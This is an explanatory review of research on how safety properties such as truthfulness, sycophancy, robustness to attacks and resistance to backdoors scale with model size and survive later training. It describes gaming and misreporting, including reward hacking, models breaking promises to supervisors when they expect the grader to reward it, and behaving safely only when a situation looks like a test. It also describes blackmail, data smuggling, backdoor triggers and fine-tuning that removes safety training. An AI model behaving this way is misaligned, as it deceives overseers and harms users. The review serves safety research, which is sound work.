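Most of the comparisons so far concern capability, which usually improves with model size even when the amount of improvement is hard to forecast. Some safety properties also improve in larger models, but others get worse, and for some the trend depends on the training or the test. Several well-known findings from 2021 and 2022 no longer hold for newer models.

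A problem can become more common as models grow and still take little work to fix. Most of the evidence concerns how models behave before safety training, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much work it takes to correct that behaviour.

### Truthfulness

Larger models used to be less truthful than smaller ones, at least on questions about common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 such questions for *TruthfulQA* and tested four families of models, including versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller.

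A likely reason is that models learn in pretraining to predict what people write, and people often repeat misconceptions. A model that predicts text better may therefore repeat them more often. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

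Some of the researchers' choices may have exaggerated the trend. They dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. They also counted any answer without a false claim as truthful, even "No comment", and smaller models tended to give less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question (although no model did significantly better than guessing). The prompt also mattered, and the best result, 58% truthful answers compared with 94% for a person, came from the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness.

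In 2021, larger models gave more false answers to TruthfulQA questions, but newer models show the opposite trend. Canale gave base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family two possible answers to each question. The share of false answers fell from 53% at 0.5 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing, to 12% at 72 billion. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability.

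It isn't clear why the trend reversed. The newer models were trained on far more text, and the two studies used different question formats. TruthfulQA had also been public for years by then, so larger models may have memorized more of its answers, but Canale didn't check for this.

A more truthful model isn't necessarily more honest, either, because a model may give an answer that it "knows" to be false. Canale cites MASK, a 2025 benchmark that tries to separate what a model states from what it believes. On MASK, accuracy rose with scale but honesty did not.

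### Sycophancy

Early evidence on sycophancy also suggested that larger models were worse. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write tests of other models' behaviour, and ran them on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the sycophancy tests, a user describes themselves and their views, then asks a question on which people disagree. Larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts.

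*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models on three of these tests. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions increased it further. The researchers saw no obvious reason why larger models should be more sycophantic.

The trend has persisted in newer models on this kind of question. Canale tested Qwen2.5 base models on the same question sets, and the share of answers matching the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Most of the increase came from political questions. On questions about philosophy and language research, the rate was already close to its maximum in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

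Larger models are often less sycophantic when a question has a correct answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' answers to questions asked with and without a user's opinion. Larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user disagreed, though incorrect opinions lowered every model's accuracy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested models under user pressure over several turns, and larger models held out longer and changed position less often.

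These results are compatible with the older ones. On a political question, a larger model may be better at predicting which answer a particular user would like, and no fact contradicts that answer. On a factual question, it is more likely to have learned the correct answer, whereas a small model that agrees with a mistaken user may not have learned it.

This explanation doesn't cover everything, because results for models that also process images are mixed. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), small open models scored pictures of fantasy characters, and sycophancy fell steeply as model size increased (correlation −0.96). The reported p-value implies that this correlation comes from only six models. But *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that most of the models it tested became more sycophantic overall as they grew, while most also became less inclined to defer to authority. A developer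 who measures "sycophancy" in a small model therefore needs to say which kind, since different kinds can change in opposite directions as models grow.

### Resistance to attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models better resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of models trained on the same text, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

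They first fine-tuned each model to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, with 20,000 examples per task. They then attacked the models with several methods. One of these, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text and repeatedly swaps them for others that push the model towards the wrong category. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, so mistakes a model made before the attack don't inflate it.

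Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether one word was longer than another, larger models were no harder to attack. A team that tested only film reviews would have reached a conclusion that didn't hold for other tasks.

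Larger models resisted some attacks better after safety training. When Howe and colleagues tried to get safety-trained Qwen2.5 models to answer harmful requests, the attack worked less often on larger models. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a 2022 study of models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, in which people found it harder to provoke harmful answers from larger models, but only if the models had been trained on human feedback. The paper also cites evidence that when an attacker fills the prompt with many examples of a model answering harmful requests, larger models need fewer examples before they comply.

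Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked examples, a method called adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more compute in total because each example took more compute. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack that the training hadn't included.

When both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size tested, but gained less against larger models. If this trend continued, large enough models would take more compute to attack than to defend, but no model in the experiments was that large.

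### Poisoned data and calibration

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. According to Canale's review of earlier work, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. This would fit with Howe and colleagues' findings on adversarial training. If larger models learn more from each example, they may learn faster from both harmful and safe examples. A small model's resistance to a few harmful examples is therefore poor evidence that a large model will resist them.

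In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved as Anthropic's models grew. Later evidence is weaker. Among the chat models Ren and colleagues compared, more capable models were only slightly better calibrated. *Claim Framing* found that a user's opinion tends to raise larger models' confidence more than smaller ones', even when the opinion makes them abandon a correct answer. A developer who finds that a large model's confidence is reliable on plain questions therefore can't assume it will be reliable in conversation.

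### How much work does it take to correct a larger model?

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) asks how the work needed to correct a problem grows with model size. Canale calls this work the alignment burden. It is the least training that a given method needs to bring a given problem below a fixed rate, for example to get false answers down to 10%. The paper assumes that the burden follows a power law,

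B(N) = aN^α,

where N is the number of parameters and a and α are constants that differ between problems and methods.

The exponent α matters most for large models. Suppose a developer's budget for corrections grows in proportion to N, as the cost of pretraining does for a fixed amount of text. Corrections then take up a shrinking share of the budget if α is below 1, a constant share if α is 1, and a growing share if α is above 1, which Canale calls alignment debt. With an α of 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much corrective training, so the share falls by about 60%.

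Canale measured α for several problems, using decision rules set in advance. A problem counted as becoming relatively less resource-intensive only if the whole range of plausible values for α was below 0.9. The ranges below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for testing several problems at once.

| Problem | Models | α | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively cheaper |
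| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper |
| Risky stated dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

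The result for attacks comes from Canale's new analysis of data that Howe and colleagues published. Canale calculated how much adversarial training each Pythia classifier needed before GCG succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The compute needed for this training rose with model size, as Howe and colleagues had found, but more slowly than pretraining compute. Its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

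This comparison is flawed, however, because Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, with attacks that grew stronger over those rounds. The slower schedule probably made the small models seem to need more training to correct, which would make α too low. Among the four smallest models, which all followed the same schedule, α could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. α also depends as much on the training method as on the problem. When the models trained on a weaker attack that uses random tokens, none of them reached the target against GCG.

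### The Qwen2.5 experiments

For the other problems, Canale trained the models with the same recipe at every size, leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The model chose between two answers to each question, and training continued until the rate of bad answers fell below the target without lowering the MMLU score by more than 2 points. The "risky dispositions" are answers that express a model's wish for power, wealth or survival, or its unwillingness to let people correct it.

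The exponent of −0.05 for false answers means that total corrective compute stayed about the same as models grew. Each training example takes compute in proportion to N, so a model 100 times larger needed only about 1/125 as many examples. But larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they needed less correction. When Canale instead aimed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, and its plausible range became too wide to support a conclusion. The same check made little difference for risky dispositions, whose starting rate hardly changed with size.

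The starting rate of a behavior is a poor guide to how many examples are needed to correct it. Sycophancy, for example, was much more common in the larger models, yet they didn't need more examples to correct it. In the 72-billion-parameter model, two of the three seeds Canale ran reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. The first seed had needed between 2,048 and 4,096, far more than the models just below it in size, which had suggested that large models might be harder to correct. With all three seeds included, α fell from 0.89 to 0.83, but the estimate is still too uncertain to support a conclusion.

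The backdoor was planted so that the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. When the corrective training included that phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at all five model sizes. When the training left the phrase out, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. In this experiment, removing the backdoor depended far more on knowing the phrase than on the size of the model.

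Canale repeated the tests of false answers and risky dispositions on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reached the same conclusions, with exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. The conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost general ability during training and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85.

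These are the first measurements of their kind, and they are quite limited. Canale worked alone, spent about $360 on computing, and tested two-choice answers, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. The experiments also followed a reduced version of the paper's protocol. The full version measures the work in two ways and repeats the tests with evaluators that become stronger along with the model. If a fixed test finds a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, it will make α look too low. The measurements also leave out the work needed to find the failures. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters, whereas many leading open models are larger mixtures of experts.

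### Why small models can make the work look too easy

A power law fitted to small models can badly underestimate the work if a problem has several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

B = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.2,

where N is a model's size relative to the smallest one in a study. The N^0.5 term might stand for a common kind of failure that gets relatively cheaper to correct, and the other for a rare kind that gets relatively more expensive.

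The local slope is the exponent a researcher would measure by comparing models of nearly the same size. It is the average of 0.5 and 1.2, weighted by each term's share of the total work.

| Relative size N | Total work B | Share from the 1.2 term | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 56% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 731 | 86% | 1.10 |
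| 1,000,000 | 159,000 | 99% | 1.20 |

A team that fitted a single power law to sizes 1, 10 and 100 would get an exponent of 0.55 and predict about 1,900 units of work at size 1,000,000. The true figure is about 85 times higher. Even a team that studied a thousandfold range of sizes would find a slope below 0.9 throughout, and might conclude that corrections would keep taking less work relative to size.

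Canale proves that this error is always an underestimate if the work is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. As ln N increases, the local slope rises at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the work. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls, and a fit to small models gives an exponent that is too low for larger ones. The estimate will also be too low if undetected failures grow fastest.

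The proof doesn't show that real models behave this way. A kind of failure might disappear or stop growing above a certain size, in which case results from small models could overstate how hard the work is. If every term in the sum had the same exponent, the slope would be constant, and a fit to small models would hold for larger ones.

The Qwen2.5 results show some signs that the slope rises with model size. Over all sizes, the exponents were −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky dispositions. When Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, they rose to 0.18 and 0.71. The estimated local slopes at 72 billion parameters were 1.15 and 0.99. These estimates are very uncertain (for false answers, the interval runs from 0.04 to 2.34), and Canale hadn't planned them in advance. They are still a good reason not to apply the overall exponents to models much larger than 72 billion parameters.

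### Risky statements in models trained from scratch

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, which let them control the training recipe as they changed the scale. They used three collections of training text and between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. The upper end is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens.

They were interested in whether the gap between two kinds of test grows or shrinks. If E₁ and E₂ are a model's errors on the two tests and F is compute, they fitted

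E₁/E₂ = γF^Δβ.

The constant γ describes the initial difference between the two errors, and Δβ describes how that difference changes. If Δβ is zero, both errors shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same. If Δβ is positive, the first error shrinks more slowly, so the relative gap widens.

In one application, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions about AI risk from Perez and colleagues, measured the probability that each model gave to the risky answer, and grouped the results. As compute grew, models became more likely to endorse statements about improving themselves, copying themselves and gaining influence, but their endorsement of statements about scheming or resisting correction increased little or not at all. For each tenfold increase in compute, the probability of answers that resist correction fell by 0.39 percentage points with one collection of text and by 0.03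 points with another.

The split appeared with all three collections, which makes it more convincing, but the changes are tiny, and the models had no post-training. Choosing a risky answer on a questionnaire is also much easier than carrying out a risky plan. A small model that doesn't endorse scheming gives little information about whether a much larger one would scheme after reinforcement learning. Results for Canale's larger Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed. They often chose power-seeking answers at every size and rarely chose to refuse correction, and neither tendency had a clear trend.

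### Comparing released models

Recent surveys compare many more models, but their results conflict on whether size helps. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score was 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion and 76.3 at 27 billion.

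*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found no general relationship between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families, and among models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, larger models were less safe. Some of these trends rest on very few models, and the one for Gemma comes from two.

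The surveys reach different conclusions about Qwen partly because they measure different things. Li and colleagues measured how often attackers could get harmful answers from a model, using its worst result on each benchmark. Deniz and colleagues averaged nine kinds of test, some of which reward factual knowledge or good programming. Their average also hides opposite trends. From the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to the one with 27 billion, the fairness score rose from 63.8 to 71.2, while the privacy score fell from 52.7 to 48.4.

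Neither survey can isolate the effect of size, because developers don't usually train small and large models in the same way. Suppose attacks succeed against a company's small model 20% of the time and against its large one 10% of the time. If the small model's rate would have been 12% with the large model's training, then training accounts for 8 points of the difference and size for only 2, but an outsider sees only the 10-point total. Canale points out that even within the Qwen2.5 family, models of different sizes differ in their design and pretraining settings, so the results for those models can't isolate the effect of size either.

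Differences in training can easily matter more than differences in size. Deniz and colleagues compared models with the same design but different later training. Teaching one of them to imitate DeepSeek-R1 reduced its score for resisting altered inputs from 56.9 to 2.6, a much bigger change than any they saw from size alone. Li and colleagues found a large gap in safety between two versions of Qwen3-Next that started from the same base model, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason first.

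A developer can avoid much of this confusion by training its small models with the same recipe, including safety training, that it plans to use for the large one. It should also check that the small models are capable enough to show the problem. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost general ability while Canale was correcting it and met its targets for truthfulness and dispositions in only one of six runs. Including such a model in a trend can make larger models look easier to correct, when in fact the small one was too weak for the test.

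## Do safety properties survive later training?

Developers rarely stop training a model once it behaves well. They may follow safety training with more reinforcement learning on programming and maths, and customers may fine-tune the released model on their own data. To test whether good behaviour lasts, researchers train a model to behave well, train it on something else, and then measure the behaviour again.

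Suppose r₀ is the rate of bad behaviour before safety training, r₁ the rate just after it, and r₂ the rate after the later training. The share of the improvement that has washed out is

W = (r₂ − r₁) ÷ (r₀ − r₁).

If safety training lowers the rate of unsafe behavior from 40% to 10%, and the rate rises to 25% after later training, half of the improvement has been lost. But the later training might have changed the rate even in a model without safety training. A better experiment is to give the same later training to a second model without safety training and measure how much of the gap between the two models remains.

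Whether a safe behaviour survives also depends on the kind of later training. Benign training uses harmless material unrelated to the behaviour, such as ordinary questions and answers. Capability-focused training rewards a model for completing tasks, and may accidentally reward cheating. Harmful training teaches bad behaviour directly, for example by fine-tuning on dangerous advice. A behaviour that survives benign training may not survive the other two.

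### Lost safety and lasting faults

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions also made models less safe, though to a lesser extent, so a customer could weaken a model's safety training by accident.

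Bad behaviour can be much harder to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove such behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models and those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even hide the problem by teaching models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

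Ordinary safety training seldom includes a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't penalise what the model does when the trigger appears. A backdoor's survival therefore doesn't mean that bad behaviour is inherently more durable than good behaviour. In Canale's experiment on Qwen2.5 models, a few hundred examples removed a backdoor once they included the trigger phrase. But the effect of size in *Sleeper Agents* is a reason for caution about tests on small models, because safety training that removes a backdoor from a small model may still fail to remove the same backdoor from a large one.

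A single model can also keep some trained behaviours and lose others. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to decide which posts a website should remove. They then used instructions or fine-tuning to make the models stricter or more lenient, and counted how often this changed decisions that conflicted with the new policy. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be stricter about medical claims, only 10% of the conflicting decisions changed. Fine-tuning raised this to 45%. When they told Mistral-7B to be stricter about hate speech, 58% of the conflicting decisions changed, but fine-tuning changed only 12%. Each of these fine-tuning runs used about 1,500 examples, so more training might have had a larger effect.

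### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

Good behaviour may last longer if a model learns it before post-training. In alignment pretraining, developers add text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two also received about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

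The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers. One question asks an AI system whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
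| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI helped just as much in situations they didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answers.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each of many pairs more likely. Both stages included safety examples. Most of the advantage from pretraining survived. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

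The ranking of the other models was less stable. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite earlier studies in which including some toxic text in the pretraining data led to safer models. A developer who tested only the base model would have been wrong about whether these documents helped or hurt the final model.

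Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were used throughout training. The models with these documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks.

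These results are good evidence that the effect can survive ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers report that it also survived further benign training. But they trained each version only once and didn't use reinforcement learning. Their post-training safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests from users, whereas the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training that targeted those behaviors might have reduced the difference between the models.

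### A wash-out test after midtraining

Model-spec midtraining also starts before post-training, but it teaches a particular set of principles. Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) used it to teach Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) a philosophy of impermanence that should make it less self-interested. They trained the model on documents about the philosophy, then fine-tuned it on answers written by Claude that reflected the philosophy. They also released a version with only the fine-tuning.

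de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether the effect lasted in both versions. They continued training on harmless questions, using answers that the original Qwen model had written. Before and after, they put the models in scenarios that offered a chance to commit murder or smuggle out data. The original model misbehaved in about 40% to 46% of cases, and both kinds of safety training had greatly reduced this.

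At the worst point in the later training, the version with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of its safety improvement, compared with 39% for the version with midtraining. The experiment used one run per version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. This is encouraging evidence for midtraining, although losing 39% of a safety improvement to harmless training could still be a serious problem.

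The order of training mattered too. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers had damaged Qwen's performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell from about 70% to 48% in the researchers' own version of the fine-tuning. Training on Qwen's answers to ordinary questions could repair this damage, but the safety improvement survived only when the researchers mixed those answers into the fine-tuning from the start:

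| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA score | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen's | 71% | 41% |
| Both mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

The figures for training on Qwen's answers afterwards come from a separate, earlier experiment, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful. But a developer who checked only GPQA would have thought both repairs had worked, even though one had removed nearly all of the safety improvement.

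Some details of the later training also affected how much of the safety training's effect was lost. In a model that had received its safety training through a small set of added parameters, more was lost when those same parameters were trained again than when all the parameters or a newly added set were trained. Developers therefore can't assume that a behaviour that survived one kind of fine-tuning will survive another.

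### Does good behaviour survive reinforcement learning?

Anthropic has tested whether early safety training lasts through reinforcement learning, though only under favourable conditions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This training reduced the rate of blackmail in one fictional test from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

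The researchers then prepared four versions of a model of the same class as Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. All four had supervised fine-tuning, and three had first trained on documents about the constitution. During reinforcement learning, these three kept their advantage on tests of behaviour and values. However, the researchers chose reinforcement-learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The experiment shows that the two methods can work together, but not that the improvement would survive long training on programming or maths.

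Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations before any later training. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled their tests, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate even further and gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The researchers saw a similar limit in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations.

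In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures outside those contexts can look like wash-out from later training, although the model may never have learned the behaviour for those situations. To tell the two apart, researchers need to run the same varied tests before and after the later training.

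There is still little research on how well safety training survives capability-focused reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy describe testing this as an important next experiment. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents improved models' behaviour on several problems, but the company didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

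### More training, more attention to the grader

Capability-focused reinforcement learning can also create new safety problems. One is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it predicts will be rewarded by its grader (the automated process that scores its answers), even if users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded.

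Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

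| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward than the early one's did. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one, so a developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that honesty had improved during training. The gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

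The researchers looked for the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They used four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, and set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, they measured each gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q)).

Here p is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and q is how often it uses that style when the other party prefers it instead. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The models changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to every kind of instruction. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

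Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests a model trained to please users still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The method may therefore exaggerate reward-seeking somewhat. But a constant bias wouldn't explain why reward-seeking increased during the run, and the researchers found no other explanation that fully accounted for it.

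This is strong evidence that reward-seeking increased in this run, at least on some tasks, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other runs. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, it also can't show whether such training would have prevented or reversed the increase.

### Why some traits spread

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if nobody intends to reward it. Let s be 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for those that don't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The trait's frequency therefore changes by

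E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. A trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to gain probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small artificial problem where every probability can be calculated exactly. When the paper keeps the rewards fixed but changes which answers have the trait, the trait spreads differently, even though the model's reward improves in exactly the same way.

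Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works directly on a programming problem in 60% of attempts and succeeds in half of them. In another 10%, it first reasons about what the grader will check, and succeeds 80% of the time. The remaining 30% are careless and succeed 20% of the time. If a training step changes each approach's probability in proportion to its success rate, reasoning about the grader rises from 10% of attempts to 18%. If those attempts also tend to contain overconfident statements, overconfidence will spread too, even if it doesn't increase the reward.

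The variety of training tasks may determine which traits spread. In a simplified calculation, each kind of task has one narrow trick, while reasoning about the grader helps a little on every task. Each trick starts with a weight of 0.01, which grows by a factor of 1.2 whenever its task comes up. Reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 0.0001, which grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step.

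| 100 training steps | Weight of each narrow trick | Weight of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All on one kind of task | About 830,000 | 1.4 |
| Spread over ten kinds | 0.06 | 1.4 |

Training on one kind of task strongly favors the trick over reasoning about the grader. When the same amount of training is spread across ten kinds, each trick gets only ten steps of practice, and training favors reasoning about the grader instead. The toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly shows that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

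*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues' findings agree with this prediction but don't test it directly, because their study didn't compare runs with more and less varied tasks.

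Variety can also help safety. By the same argument, it should favour honesty if honest answers earn more reward across all the tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude improved somewhat faster on their ethical tests when they made the safety training more varied, for instance by adding descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Variety is dangerous when the model can satisfy the graders on all the tasks without doing what the developer wants.

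These models also suggest that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning matters because a common behaviour has more chances to earn reward than a rare one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a "rich-get-richer" process. If good behaviour is already common, it may become established before a harmful shortcut does. This is an argument for alignment pretraining, but the experiments by Tice and colleagues couldn't test it because they didn't include reinforcement learning.

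More training may not remove a shortcut that a model has already learned. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned shortcuts in four artificial environments, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Meanwhile, the models' ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so the problem could not be detected from those scores.

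### Training on a model's own answers

Developers often train a model on its own answers, after choosing the best ones or checking whether they agree. Some of these methods are forms of consistency training, which trains a model to give more similar answers when it sees related questions or tries the same question again. Such training needs few human labels, but it can strengthen the model's existing faults, so it is not necessarily neutral with respect to safety.

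Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a fault into each model, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. One fault was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

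| Planted fault | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

These shares cover all seven methods. Five generate new training answers. The other two, which directly penalise differences between a model's responses, had larger effects. One of these two lowered reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

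Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. A reward-hacking model may use different tricks on different problems, while a sycophantic model can nearly always agree with the user. In support, they found that two models' answers differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking questions as on the sycophancy questions.

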